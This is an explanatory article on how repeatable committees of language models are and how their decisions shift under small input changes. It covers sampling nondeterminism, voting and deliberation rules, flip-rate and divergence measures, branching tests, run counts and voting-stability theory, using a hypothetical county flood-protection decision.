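# Repeatability and sensitivity to small input changes in committees of language models

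## What a committee of language models is, and what makes its answer stable

A committee of language models is a set of calls to one or more large language models, with a further step that combines their outputs into one decision. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The members may be copies of a single model or models from different companies. They may vote without access to one another's answers, or debate for many rounds first. Developers use committees to answer exam questions, grade other AI systems, write research reports and compare policy options.

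Studies of committees usually test whether the combined answer is right more often than a single model's. But a committee with a good average score can still give different recommendations when run twice on the same file, or change its recommendation because someone turned a paragraph into bullet points. The reasons begin with how a language model generates text.

### How a model produces text

Language models generate text by predicting what comes next (Noble, 2024, *What is LLM Temperature?*). They predict one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A 500-token answer is therefore a series of 500 choices, each dependent on all the earlier ones, so one different token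 near the start changes the input to every later step.

Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG* gives an example with three candidate words. At temperature 1, "spaceman" has a probability of 66.5%, "toy" 24.5% and "friend" 9.0%. The probability of "spaceman" rises to 86.7% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 50.6% at 2. The words always stay in the same order because the software divides every score by the same number, but the chance of drawing a word other than the most likely one changes. At temperature 0.1, that chance can shrink to a few in 100,000.

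At temperature 0, the model should always take the token with the highest score, a rule called greedy decoding. In principle the same input then always gives the same output, but commercial services still vary at temperature 0. This is mainly because the computation for one user's request depends on how busy the server is, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical account by the AI company Thinking Machines. Greedy decoding also remains sensitive to small changes when two tokens have almost the same score, because a tiny shift in the scores is enough to change which one the model takes.

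Many users can no longer choose greedy decoding. According to Real Python, Anthropic's programming interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had to use the providers' defaults for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, because these models offered no temperature setting.

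### Forms of committee

The simplest committee is one model that answers the same question many times, with the most common answer winning. Researchers call this self-consistency. It needs a temperature above 0, since perfectly greedy decoding would return the same answer every time. A developer can also put the question to several different models and count their votes. Both arrangements are voting panels, in which members answer without seeing each other's answers.

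Panels of AI judges work this way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, maintains Inspect, a software package for testing AI models that includes tools for running such panels. *Model Grading*, part of Inspect's documentation, describes how a user can name several models as graders, for instance one each from Google, Anthropic and Meta. Each model grades the work independently, and a grade stands only if more than half of the panel returns it. The threshold stays the same when a model produces no readable grade, so if too few of the remaining models agree, the panel gives no grade. Under a looser rule, the order in which the user listed the models could decide the grade.

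The members of a deliberating committee read and answer each other's messages over several rounds before deciding. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of ending such a discussion. Their standard committee had three copies of one Llama 3 model, each with an expert persona suited to the question. Under the three consensus rules, the members worked on a shared solution until more than half, more than 66% or all of them agreed. Under the four voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then chose among the proposals by casting one vote each, ranking them, approving as many as they liked, or dividing up to 25 points among them. A tie led to another round.

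The rule for combining answers is as much a part of the committee as the models in it, because it can strongly affect the results. On a set of long murder mysteries, voting averaged 54.8% accuracy and consensus 28.4%, with nothing else changed. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases, because the members tended to approve everything. On another set of reasoning questions, accuracy rose gradually as Kaesberg and colleagues added members, but fell gradually as they added rounds of discussion before the vote.

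Longer deliberations are more like meetings. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, studied committees of five members over 20 rounds. In every round, each member wrote an argument and scored its support for each of three policy options. Some of these committees had assigned roles, including a chair to draw the discussion together. In other designs, the chair writes the final recommendation instead of the committee taking a vote.

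Commercial products have adopted simpler versions. Microsoft announced two of them for Researcher, the research assistant in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in the product blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). In Critique, one model plans, searches and drafts, and a second reviews the draft and produces the final report. In Council, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a complete report on the same question, and a judge model summarizes where the two agree and diverge. Microsoft offers Council through an early-access program and says users can then choose between the outputs "with higher confidence". Council is not quite a committee in the strict sense, because the user makes the final choice.

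The evidence published with Critique is about the quality of its answers. On a benchmark of 100 research tasks, Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in the benchmark's original paper, averaged over five independent runs per question. The announcement doesn't include how much the five runs on each question differed, which matters because a customer who asks once gets only one run.

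### Four properties of an answer

In a hypothetical case, a county has $4 million for flood protection and can raise its levee, buy out the 30 lowest-lying homes or restore a wetland upstream. A clerk puts the costs, damage estimates and legal limits into a two-page file and submits it to a committee of five models, which recommends the buyout.

The committee's answer is accurate if the buyout is the right choice. To judge that, the county needs to compare the answer with something outside the committee, such as a record of what each measure achieved in similar places.

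Repeatability is whether a committee produces the same result when it is run again with the same input and settings. The strictest version is an exact replay, in which every token of the second run matches the first. A looser version requires only the same decision, even if the members reach it through different arguments.

Suppose a state auditor runs the same file a year later on other computers. Whether the committee again recommends the buyout is a question of reproducibility. A committee that gives the clerk the same answer every time may still give the auditor a different one. Thinking Machines points out that a computation can give identical results every time on one machine and a different result on another type of graphics chip or another version of the software. The differences start as rounding errors but can grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism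 in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number of chips, their version or the number of requests processed together can alter responses significantly, even under greedy decoding. The effect is greatest in reasoning models, because a rounding difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows.

Input sensitivity is how much the result changes when the input changes in a way that should not matter. Suppose a colleague tidies the clerk's file by replacing paragraphs with bullet points and "30" with "thirty". This is a meaning-preserving change because every fact, number, option and constraint stays the same. If the committee now switches its recommendation to the levee, the county has a problem that rerunning the original file, however many times, would not have revealed. The committee should still respond to changes that matter, such as halving the budget, because a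 committee that recommended the levee whatever the file contained would be perfectly stable but useless.

In working systems, rerunning a request can also change its input slightly. Inspect's default grading prompts include a new random code each time, so that the text being graded cannot include a convincing fake of the markers that separate it from the instructions. The code is irrelevant to what is being graded, but it makes each request slightly different, and UK AISI warns that grading the same material again may not reproduce the original grades exactly.

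A committee can be perfectly repeatable and still be sensitive to small changes in its input. If the clerk ran ten wordings of the flood file ten times each, every wording might return the same decision on all ten of its runs, yet six wordings might lead to the buyout and four to the levee. Someone who tested only the original file would see ten identical answers and conclude that the matter was settled. Shimao and colleagues found this pattern in real committees. Even when they arranged the computation so that reruns were identical, small changes to the text that preserved its meaning often altered the final recommendation.

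Average accuracy can also hide instability. Suppose two committees each get 80% of a set of two-option cases right. The first gets the same cases right on every run. The second has an 80% chance of being right on each case, independently on each run, so two of its runs will disagree on about 32% of the cases. The county could at least learn which kinds of case to keep away from the first committee, but it couldn't do this with the second, which is equally likely to be wrong on every case.

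Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about AI agents, which are models equipped with tools such as web browsing, and measured the properties separately. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times unchanged and also in five paraphrased versions. Over that period, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved only slightly. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. These were single agents, so the results are not direct evidence about committees, but they do show that a committee builder cannot count on better models to be steadier.

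### Stability where there is no answer key

When a committee gives unstable answers to a sum or a coding task, someone can test the answers and keep the one that works. Policy choices seldom allow this, because they depend on how much weight to give to conflicting values. In the flood case, the buyout may prevent the most damage but also break up a neighbourhood, and records of past floods don't show how to weigh one against the other. One of the few tests open to the county is to rerun the committee and reword the question to see whether the recommendation stays the same.

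Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes one such committee, ADEPT, in which six AI personas debate a hard medical decision through opening statements, rebuttals and a secret ballot. The system's developer tested it on a choice among four rules for allocating scarce ventilators during the COVID pandemic. After running one panel, the developer replaced two of its members, a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, with a Kantian philosopher and a legal specialist. Both panels voted four to two to rank patients by prognosis and break ties with a weighted lottery. But three of the four personas who sat on both panels changed their votes. The nurse, for example, moved to the winning side after the legal specialist raised the risk of lawsuits.

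The developer attributes this to the panel's membership, and the logged arguments support that. But the post reports only one debate for each panel, and without reruns of the first panel, nobody can tell how many of those votes would have changed anyway. The example also shows that a decision can stay the same while the reasons for it change, which matters to a hospital board that has to defend its policy in public.

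Some instability may be harmless. If two options are about equally good, a committee that wavers between them reflects a close case, which its users would benefit from knowing. But a single run does not reveal this instability. Shimao and colleagues note that the transcript of one deliberation can look coherent and well argued even when a slightly different wording would have produced an equally presentable case for something else.

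Many people expect a committee to reduce this problem, since combining several erratic models should average out their individual quirks. The classic support is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result which holds that if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes more reliable as voters join. For example, if five independent members each have a 70% chance of being right on a two-option question, the majority is right about 84% of the time. The majority is also more repeatable. If every run draws fresh votes, two runs of the panel agree 73% of the time, compared with 58% for a single member.

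The members of such a panel will still disagree, which is not a sign of failure. In the same example, at least one of the five dissents in 83% of ballots. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Fujie, 2026) shows that visible dissent becomes almost certain as advisers join a voting panel, even when all of them are competent and independent. A split vote within one run is therefore different from a change of decision between runs.

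The weakest part of the expectation is its assumption that members are independent. Copies of one model share its blind spots, and models from different companies may share some too. Deliberation makes members less independent by design, since each reads and responds to what the others wrote. A stray remark in the second round becomes part of every member's input in the third. Shimao and colleagues describe such a committee as a feedback system, and feedback can amplify a small difference as easily as average it out.

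## How repeatability and sensitivity are measured

Researchers run a committee many times, on the same input or on several rewordings of it, and compare the results to find out whether the committee amplifies small differences or averages them out. The simplest measures use only the final decisions. Others use the members' opinions from each round, which show when the runs diverged and how far apart they ended.

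### Counting changed decisions

Suppose the county with the flood file runs its committee 20 times on the same text, and 11 runs recommend the buyout and nine the levee. The flip rate is the share of runs that did not return the most common decision:

flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common decision ÷ all runs) = 1 − 11/20 = 0.45

Shimao and colleagues found that committees of language models run on commercial services are unstable from run to run even at temperature 0, so the county can't assume that all 20 runs will agree.

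Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two of the runs, picked at random, differ. Twenty runs form 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs. Each of the 11 buyout runs differs from each of the nine levee runs, so 99 pairs disagree:

pairwise disagreement = disagreeing pairs ÷ all pairs = 99/190 = 0.52

Pairwise disagreement is the better figure for a county that wants to know how often a second run would contradict the first. It also distinguishes some splits that the flip rate does not. When half the runs choose the buyout, the flip rate is 0.50 whether the other half all choose the levee or divide between the levee and the wetland. Pairwise disagreement is higher in the divided case, and so is entropy, a measure of spread that sums −p × log₂ p over the options, where p is each option's share of the runs.

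| Split of 20 runs | Flip rate | Pairwise disagreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 19–1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 11–9 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 10–10 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 10–5–5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 1.50 |
| 7–7–6 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.58 |

The flip rate can exceed one half when a judge has three options. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, with a tie as a third possible verdict. On one reasoning question the flip rate reached 56%, meaning that the most common verdict received 22 of the 50 votes. Yagubyan describes this as worse than an even split, but a judge choosing at random among three verdicts would have a flip rate close to 67%.

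"Flip rate" has several definitions, so readers who compare papers need to check which one each paper uses. Yagubyan uses the one above. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, uses the term for pairwise disagreement, averaged over all the items in a test. If ten runs split nine to one, Yagubyan's formula gives 0.10, while Ayyagari's gives 0.20 because 9 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree. When changes are rare, the second figure is about double the first. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) uses another measure, the share of a benchmark's prompts whose outcome changed even though the setup stayed the same. That share was 21.2% for a pair of models chosen because they were almost evenly matched.

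Ayyagari also splits the average into two parts. The waver fraction is the share of items on which the verdict changed at least once, and the conditional intensity is the average pairwise disagreement on those items alone. In a pilot with 50 prompts and ten runs of each, the verdict changed on 20% of the prompts, and the average pairwise disagreement on those prompts was 32.2%. Multiplying the two gives the overall rate of 6.4%. The split is useful because a judge that occasionally changes its verdict on many questions needs a different remedy from one whose verdicts are nearly random on a few.

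However, the waver fraction depends on the number of runs. If each run has a 5% chance of returning a minority verdict, ten runs will reveal the wavering about 40% of the time and 20 runs about 64% of the time. Ayyagari therefore warns against comparing waver fractions from different numbers of runs. The flip rate also depends on the number of runs, but less strongly. A committee that is equally likely to choose either of two options averages a flip rate of 0.41 over 20 runs but 0.31 over five, because chance usually puts one option ahead, and by a larger share when there are fewer runs. Pairwise disagreement averages 0.50 in both cases, so it is safer for comparing studies with different numbers of runs.

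These figures all describe single questions, but a benchmark's overall score can be much steadier. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, the rerun that changed a fifth of the individual outcomes moved the overall score by 0.5 to 1.2 points. Ayyagari's main judge changed about 5% of its verdicts between runs but never changed which models ranked in the top one, three or five. Changes in opposite directions cancel over hundreds of prompts. This can't happen for a county with one flood file, so the single-question rate is the relevant one for policy committees.

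### Separating wording from noise

Decision fragility is the flip-rate formula applied to reworded inputs. If the clerk prepares 20 wordings of the flood file and the committee recommends the buyout for 12, the levee for five and the wetland for three, the fragility is 1 − 12/20 = 0.40. A fragility of 0.60 would mean the most common recommendation appeared for only eight of the 20 wordings.

How to read that number depends on the computer system. Where identical reruns give identical text, every change of decision comes from the wording. On a commercial service some of the 20 decisions might have changed anyway, so the experimenter has to measure the ordinary variation and allow for it. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, did this for models that read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy and then rule the behaviour safe or unsafe.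 Their measure is:

excess flip rate = (verdicts that change under rewording) − (verdicts that change on an identical rerun)

Subtracting the rate at which verdicts change on identical inputs can reverse a comparison between models. When Weng and colleagues reworded the policy, GPT-5.4-mini changed about 7.9% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 4.3%. On identical inputs, GPT-5.4-mini still changed 6.8% and Claude Haiku 0.7%. Rewording therefore added 3.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 1.1 for GPT-5.4-mini, and the second figure is too small to distinguish from chance. A user who cares only about how often the answer changes would still prefer Claude Haiku, but someone trying to repair the system needs to know that GPT-5.4-mini's changes come mostly from poor repeatability and Claude Haiku's mostly from sensitivity to wording.

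For a committee, the same correction requires running each wording several times. In the earlier case, ten wordings were run ten times each, and six always led to the buyout and four always to the levee. None of the 450 pairs of runs that share a wording disagree. Of the 4,500 pairs with different wordings, 2,400 disagree, or 53%. The excess is 53 percentage points, all due to wording. If both rates had been 53%, none of the disagreement would have been attributed to wording.

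When there are many questions, researchers can also compare whole sets of answers. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 equivalent prompts for the same labelling task and calculated, for every pair of prompts, the share of items to which both gave the same label. For graded labels, such as six steps from true to false, Liu gives partial credit:

agreement on one item = 1 − (distance between the two labels ÷ greatest possible distance)

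Two neighbouring labels on a six-step scale thus have an agreement of 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. Liu reports both the mean over all 190 pairs of prompts and the standard deviation. The standard deviation is useful because a high mean can hide one or two prompts that disagree with all the rest. When GPT-4o mini sorted 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, its accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt.

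### Checking that a rewording keeps the meaning

These measurements assume that the rewordings mean the same thing as the original. If a paraphrase omits the county's spending limit, a different recommendation may be correct.

Shimao and colleagues used 20 versions of each policy scenario: the original, ten rephrasings written by an AI model and nine versions that changed only the formatting. They screened the candidates by hand to make sure that each kept every number, option, constraint and case, as well as the decision the committee had to make. The formatting-only versions are safer evidence because they are unlikely to change the meaning.

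Weng and colleagues checked their rewritten policies more strictly. A model that was not among the judges being tested wrote them, and software discarded any that were identical to the original, differed too much from it in length or lacked the words for the verdict. Three people then independently compared 500 rewrites with their originals on six points: the strength of each obligation, its scope, its exceptions, the burden of proof, the default verdict and the implied level of acceptable risk. A rewrite passed only if all three people found all six points unchanged. Of the rewrites meant to be equivalent to the original, 97% passed at first, and the experimenters replaced the rest until they passed too.

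Rewrites that keep a policy's meaning can still change its emphasis. Moving the exceptions from the middle of a policy to a section at the front produced some of the largest excess flip rates, up to 9.1%. The annotators had certified that these rewrites kept the meaning, but Weng and colleagues accept that the move may make a different obligation stand out. Similarly, listing the levee first among the options in a policy brief changes no facts but may still favour it.

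Yagubyan's test of prompt wording used a looser standard. Changing the prompt altered the majority verdict in five of 20 cases. Yagubyan calls the two prompts semantically equivalent, but one also included step-by-step instructions for making the comparison, so some of the five changes may be due to those instructions rather than the wording.

A good test also includes changes that should alter the answer. Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, and only one of the more than 500 changes went from safe to unsafe. A similar test for the flood committee would halve the budget and check whether the committee stops recommending options the county can no longer afford.

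### Measuring the distance between discussions

Two runs of a 20-round discussion may end with the same recommendation even if one was nearly unanimous and the other almost tied. Members of Shimao and colleagues' committees score the options in every round, and comparing these scores can reveal differences that the final decisions don't show.

The first step is to average the members' scores into a mean preference vector. Suppose three members of the flood committee divide their support as 0.6 for the buyout, 0.2 for the levee and 0.2 for the wetland, while the other two put 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The average is:

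mean preference = (sum of the members' scores) ÷ (number of members) = (0.44, 0.36, 0.20)

Five members who all held exactly those middling views would produce the same vector, so the vector shows the committee's overall position but not how much its members disagree.

Next comes the distance between runs. For two runs, it is the ordinary straight-line distance between their mean preference vectors: subtract one from the other, square the three differences, add them and take the square root. D(t) is the average of these distances over all pairs of runs at round t. With R runs,

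D(t) = [2 ÷ (R(R − 1))] × (sum of the distances between all pairs at round t)

If three runs give the vectors (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) and (0.50, 0.20, 0.30), the distances between them are 0.14, 0.14 and 0.24, so their mean, D(t), is about 0.18. If each vector's scores add up to 1, two runs can be at most 1.41 apart, which happens when each gives all its support to a different option. For 20 runs and three options, D(t) can't exceed about 0.99.

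The divergence slope λ summarizes how D(t) changes. Shimao and colleagues take the natural logarithm of D(t) for each round from 3 to 20 and fit a straight line through the 18 points. The slope of that line is λ, which for these particular rounds works out as:

λ = [sum of (t − 11.5) × ln D(t)] ÷ 484.5

Round 20 is 17 steps after round 3, so the distance on the fitted line grows by a factor of exp(17λ) between them. This factor is about 2.3 when λ is 0.05, and a λ of 0 means no trend. If every run is identical, λ is undefined because D(t) is zero in every round and has no logarithm.

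The name λ comes from the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast two nearly identical states of a system separate. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, the gap grows by a roughly constant percentage per unit of time while it is still small. Shimao and colleagues call their λ an operational index of instability and say that it does not prove chaos in the mathematical sense.

### What λ can and cannot show

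λ measures growth, not size. If D(t) rises from 0.02 in round 3 to 0.10 in round 20, it has grown fivefold and λ is about 0.095. If it rises from 0.30 to 0.45, λ is only 0.024. Yet the second committee is probably the less reliable of the two. Suppose the buyout leads the levee by 0.30 in the mean preferences and the final decision follows those preferences. A run has to move a distance of at least 0.21 to erase the lead. Few runs of the first committee will be that far from the others, but many runs of the second will be.

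A positive λ alone does not indicate how often the recommendation changes, so Shimao and colleagues also report decision fragility for their replayable committees. λ was positive in nearly all of their 12 policy scenarios, while fragility was especially high in four of them.

The distance has a ceiling, so its growth must also slow down eventually. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to a small reasoning model's internal representation of a prompt and compared the texts it then wrote under greedy decoding. They point out that an exponent is meaningful only before the distance levels off. A committee whose runs separate completely in the first four rounds will have a λ close to zero for rounds 3 to 20, even though it is highly unstable.

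They also found that the distance seldom grew smoothly. In about 90% of pairs, the two texts stayed identical for a while, and the hidden difference sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the texts quickly diverged. An exponential curve fits such a jump badly, so Jaca and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the first-divergence time, which is the number of tokens before two runs first differ. The equivalent for a committee would be the first round in which two transcripts differ.

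Averaging over pairs of runs can turn sudden jumps into a smooth curve. Suppose that every pair is either identical or 0.40 apart, and that the share of separated pairs rises steadily from 10% in round 3 to 50% in round 20. The average, D(t), then rises from 0.04 to 0.20, although no pair has drifted apart gradually. Plotting the individual pairs would show the jumps.

The most serious difficulty is that, on commercial services, new random variation can enter in every round and make repeated runs diverge even if the committee amplifies nothing. Shimao and colleagues calculate λ on these services by comparing repeated runs of one input. On their own computer, where reruns are identical, they compare reworded inputs.

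The standard model for this is a random walk, in which each step adds a fresh random push. The average squared distance from the start grows in proportion to time, so the typical distance grows as √t, as does the distance between two independent walks. Putting √t into the formula for λ gives 0.051, about the same as real exponential growth of 5% a round. A good fit does not distinguish the two, because a straight line through the logarithms accounts for 94% of the variation in the √t curve. A positive λ of this size from noisy reruns therefore does not prove that small differences amplify themselves.

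Runs can also diverge when the system doesn't amplify differences. *Characterization of chaos in random maps* explains that the Lyapunov exponent of a noisy system compares two paths that receive the same random pushes. Paths that receive different pushes can end up far apart even when the exponent is negative. For example, a committee might reduce any existing difference between runs by 10% each round, while each run also gets its own random push. Its true exponent is −0.105, because differences die out when the pushes are the same. With separate pushes, D(t) still grows by a factor of about 1.45 between rounds 3 and 20, and the fitted λ is +0.017.

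One way to tell exponential growth from a random walk is to compare the early and late slopes. The slope stays constant under exponential growth, whereas under a random walk it falls from 0.098 per round between rounds 3 and 8 to 0.029 between rounds 15 and 20. But exponential growth also slows near its ceiling, and 18 points are few for separating the two. *Chaos or Noise* describes the general problem that the exact definition of the exponent requires infinitely small differences and infinitely long records, which real data lack. The paper instead uses an exponent for differences of a given size. For committees, this would mean separately reporting how many rounds gaps of 0.02 and 0.20 take to double.

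Exact replay removes outside noise, so any separation between reworded versions must start with the wording. It does not show that the separation grows exponentially. *How far can stochastic and deterministic views be reconciled?* (2012) describes a fully deterministic rule whose output, used as the steps of a walk, spreads out at the same rate as a random walk, which is slower than exponential growth. For a county, the shape of the growth curve hardly matters, since a changed recommendation is a problem either way. The shape does matter for claims about cause and for predicting what would happen if the discussion went on for 40 rounds.

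### Shuffling the rounds and restarting the discussion

A permutation test can check whether D(t) rises more than chance would explain. The experimenter shuffles the order of the rounds many times, say 2,000, and calculates the slope of each shuffled series. If the real slope is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the distances probably depend on the order of the rounds. However, any curve that rises in every round has a larger slope than any other ordering of its values, so the √t curve passes as easily as an exponential one. The test can therefore support the claim that distances rise, but not a claim about why. It also gives too many false positives when neighbouring rounds resemble each other, as they do in a discussion, because shuffling removes that resemblance and makes ordinary drift look unusual.

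In a branching test, the experimenter saves the complete state of a committee partway through a discussion and continues from it many times, for example 30 times at a temperature of 0.7. All the continuations share the same transcript up to that point, so any difference between their endings must have arisen after the restart. Restarting the flood committee after round 5 and again after round 15 would show when the recommendation became more or less fixed. Because sampling at this temperature adds new randomness at every token, the test measures how open the outcome still is at the restart but doesn't isolate the effect of one small change.

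To measure the effect of a single change, an experimenter has to replay everything else exactly. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) built such a test in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*. They first replay the original run unchanged, a control they call a no-op replay, and continue only if every token matches. Without that control, a difference might come from the replay software rather than the change.

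They choose where to intervene by the token margin:

token margin = score of the first-choice token − score of the second choice

If the two scores are 14.20 and 14.15, the margin is 0.05, and a very small change to the numbers inside the model can reverse their order. The same change will not reverse the order if the second score is 9.00. The change is made at one late layer, and its size is a chosen fraction of the size of those numbers. The recorded result is whether the text differs from the original within the next ten tokens.

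A changed token may not change anything important, so Shimao and Khern-am-nuai count three outcomes separately: different text, different preferences and a different final decision. After a successful push at a low-margin token, the text stayed different in all 15 continuations. Preferences or the final decision changed in four, including three in which the decision changed. Someone who compared only the transcripts would have called all 15 unstable. The 15 were selected because the push had worked, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often a stray token changes a committee's decision.

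They also measure the area under the curve of preference distance, which is roughly the distance between the changed and the original run added up over the remaining rounds. It reflects both how large a departure was and how long it lasted. A run that departs by 0.10 for five rounds and then returns has an area of about 0.5, even though its last round and its decision match the original. λ doesn't capture this because it measures only the trend.

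### How many runs are enough

Suppose the county runs its file 20 times and gets the buyout every time. The observed flip rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If each run has a chance q of giving another answer, the chance of getting 20 buyouts in a row is (1 − q)²⁰, which falls to 5% when q is 13.9%. The county can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 14%, or one run in seven. The same calculation gives the limits for other numbers of runs.

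| Identical decisions in a row | True flip rate could still be as high as (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns for benchmarks with AI judges. That number is reasonable for estimating an average over hundreds or thousands of items, but it provides very little information about any one item.

A split result is uncertain too. With 11 runs for the buyout and nine for the levee, the levee's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66%, so the county cannot tell which recommendation is more common. Yagubyan measured how many runs it takes for the majority to match the verdict of all 50. One run matched 86.6% of the time. On average, three runs were enough for a 90% match and 11 for 95%. On the less stable half of the questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 runs did not reach 95%. If a committee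 truly favours one of two options by 55 to 45, it would take roughly 270 runs to have a 95% chance that the majority picks the favoured option, and by then it is more useful to know that the options are nearly tied.

Comparing two committee designs takes more runs than people might expect. If one design shows no flips in 20 runs and the other shows four in 20, the difference could easily be due to chance. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, two equally stable designs would show a gap at least that large about 11% of the time. A difference of five flips to none would be just large enough to be significant at the usual 5% level.

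The 14% bound assumes that the runs are a random sample, but with reworded inputs they can't be, because nobody can draw a random sample of all the ways to word a flood file. Twenty rewordings that all lead to the buyout are evidence only about the kinds of rewording tested. A county that tested only changes of format would still know little about the effect of paraphrasing.

D(t) and λ need similar care, because the 190 pairs in a set of 20 runs are not independent. Each run appears in 19 pairs. If 19 runs agree exactly and one is 0.50 away from the rest, that one run raises D(t) from zero to 0.05. Shimao and colleagues therefore calculate their margins of error by resampling whole runs, so that one stray run is not treated as 19 independent observations.

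## Theory: when combining models damps small changes and when it amplifies them

Simple mathematical models of voting and discussion show when a committee is steadier or less steady than its members. A vote doesn't count how strongly each member prefers an option, so most small changes of opinion don't affect the result, but a few reverse it. A discussion is harder to predict because of the feedback between rounds.

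### When a vote keeps its result

Suppose the flood committee is a voting panel that recommends the buyout, and a colleague then rewords the file. If more than half of the members choose the buyout under both wordings, the recommendation cannot change, because those members form a majority in both votes however the others vote.

A committee's decision can change even when most members keep their answers. After a 3–2 vote for the buyout, the decision reverses if one buyout supporter switches to the levee. Reversing a 4–1 vote takes two switches, and reversing a 5–0 vote takes three.

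Suppose each of the five members has a 10% chance of switching between the buyout and the levee when the wording changes, independently of the others. A unanimous vote changes only if at least three members switch:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or 0.9%

A 3–2 vote for the buyout changes whenever more buyout supporters than levee supporters switch. One switch is enough if both levee supporters stay put, two are needed if one of them moves, and all three if both do:

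0.81 × 0.271 + 0.18 × 0.028 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.2246, or about 22%

| First vote | Decision changes if members switch 10% of the time | Decision changes if members switch 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 4–1 | 4.7% | 0.06% |
| 3–2 | 22% | 2.9% |
| One member alone | 10% | 1% |

After a 3–2 vote, the panel is less steady than one member because any one of the three in the majority can overturn the result by switching sides. Whether a panel helps overall depends on how often its votes are close. If the first votes are like coin tosses, 62.5% of ballots split 3–2 and the decision changes in 15.6% of cases. If each member initially has a 90% chance of choosing the buyout, the decision changes in only 3.9% of cases.

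More members don't cure a close vote. O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, gives the chance that independent switches change the result for a very large, evenly divided electorate. If each voter switches with probability δ, it is:

chance of a changed result = arccos(1 − 2δ) ÷ π

This is about 20% when δ is 10%, and 6.4% when δ is 1%. The panel becomes steadier as its members do, but more slowly, so its rate of change rises from about twice that of a single member to about six times.

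A cleverer voting rule would not help much. O'Donnell shows that letting one voter decide is the most stable of the rules that give both options an equal chance. *Noise stability of functions with low influences* proves that simple majority is the most stable rule in large electorates if no voter may have much influence. Giving some members more weight does not remove the basic stability of voting. In *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*, Peres discusses a bound under which the chance of a changed result falls to zero as vote switches become rarer, whatever the weights and number of voters. All of these results assume that first votes are as random as coin tosses, so they describe close questions, not easy ones.

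### What shared errors do

So far we have assumed that the members switch independently, but a misleading phrase in the flood file might affect all five at once. Suppose that 5% of rewordings make every member switch together, and that for the rest, each member switches independently with a probability of 5.3%. Each member still switches about 10% of the time overall, but a unanimous vote now changes in 5.1% of cases instead of 0.9%. Adding members can't bring this below 5%, because the shared switches affect the new members too.

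Shared errors also make agreement less informative. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time on a two-option question. If the advisers are independent, all 14 are wrong on about one question in 20 million. This rises to about one in 2,000 when the hidden variables that determine their answers have a correlation of 0.2, and one in 66 when the correlation is 0.5. Correlated panels also looked more united. The share of questions with at least two advisers on each side fell from 95% for independent advisers to 82.5% at a correlation of 0.2 and 63% at 0.5.

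Models in real panels can be strongly correlated. Sasahara and colleagues cite an audit in which nine leading models, acting as judges, supplied only about two independent votes. How this affects stability depends on what the models share. A fixed blind spot doesn't reduce repeatability, because it produces the same wrong answer on every run, but a shared reaction to a phrase makes the panel sensitive to changes in its input.

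### Why a reliable panel still looks divided

Even competent, independent members often disagree, and a theorem by Sasahara and colleagues shows how often. It defines visible dissent as at least two votes on each side, so a lone dissenter does not count. For K independent advisers, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p:

chance of visible dissent = 1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

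The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. The formula applies to panels of four or more. When 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in over 99.999% of cases, but dissent is visible in 61%.

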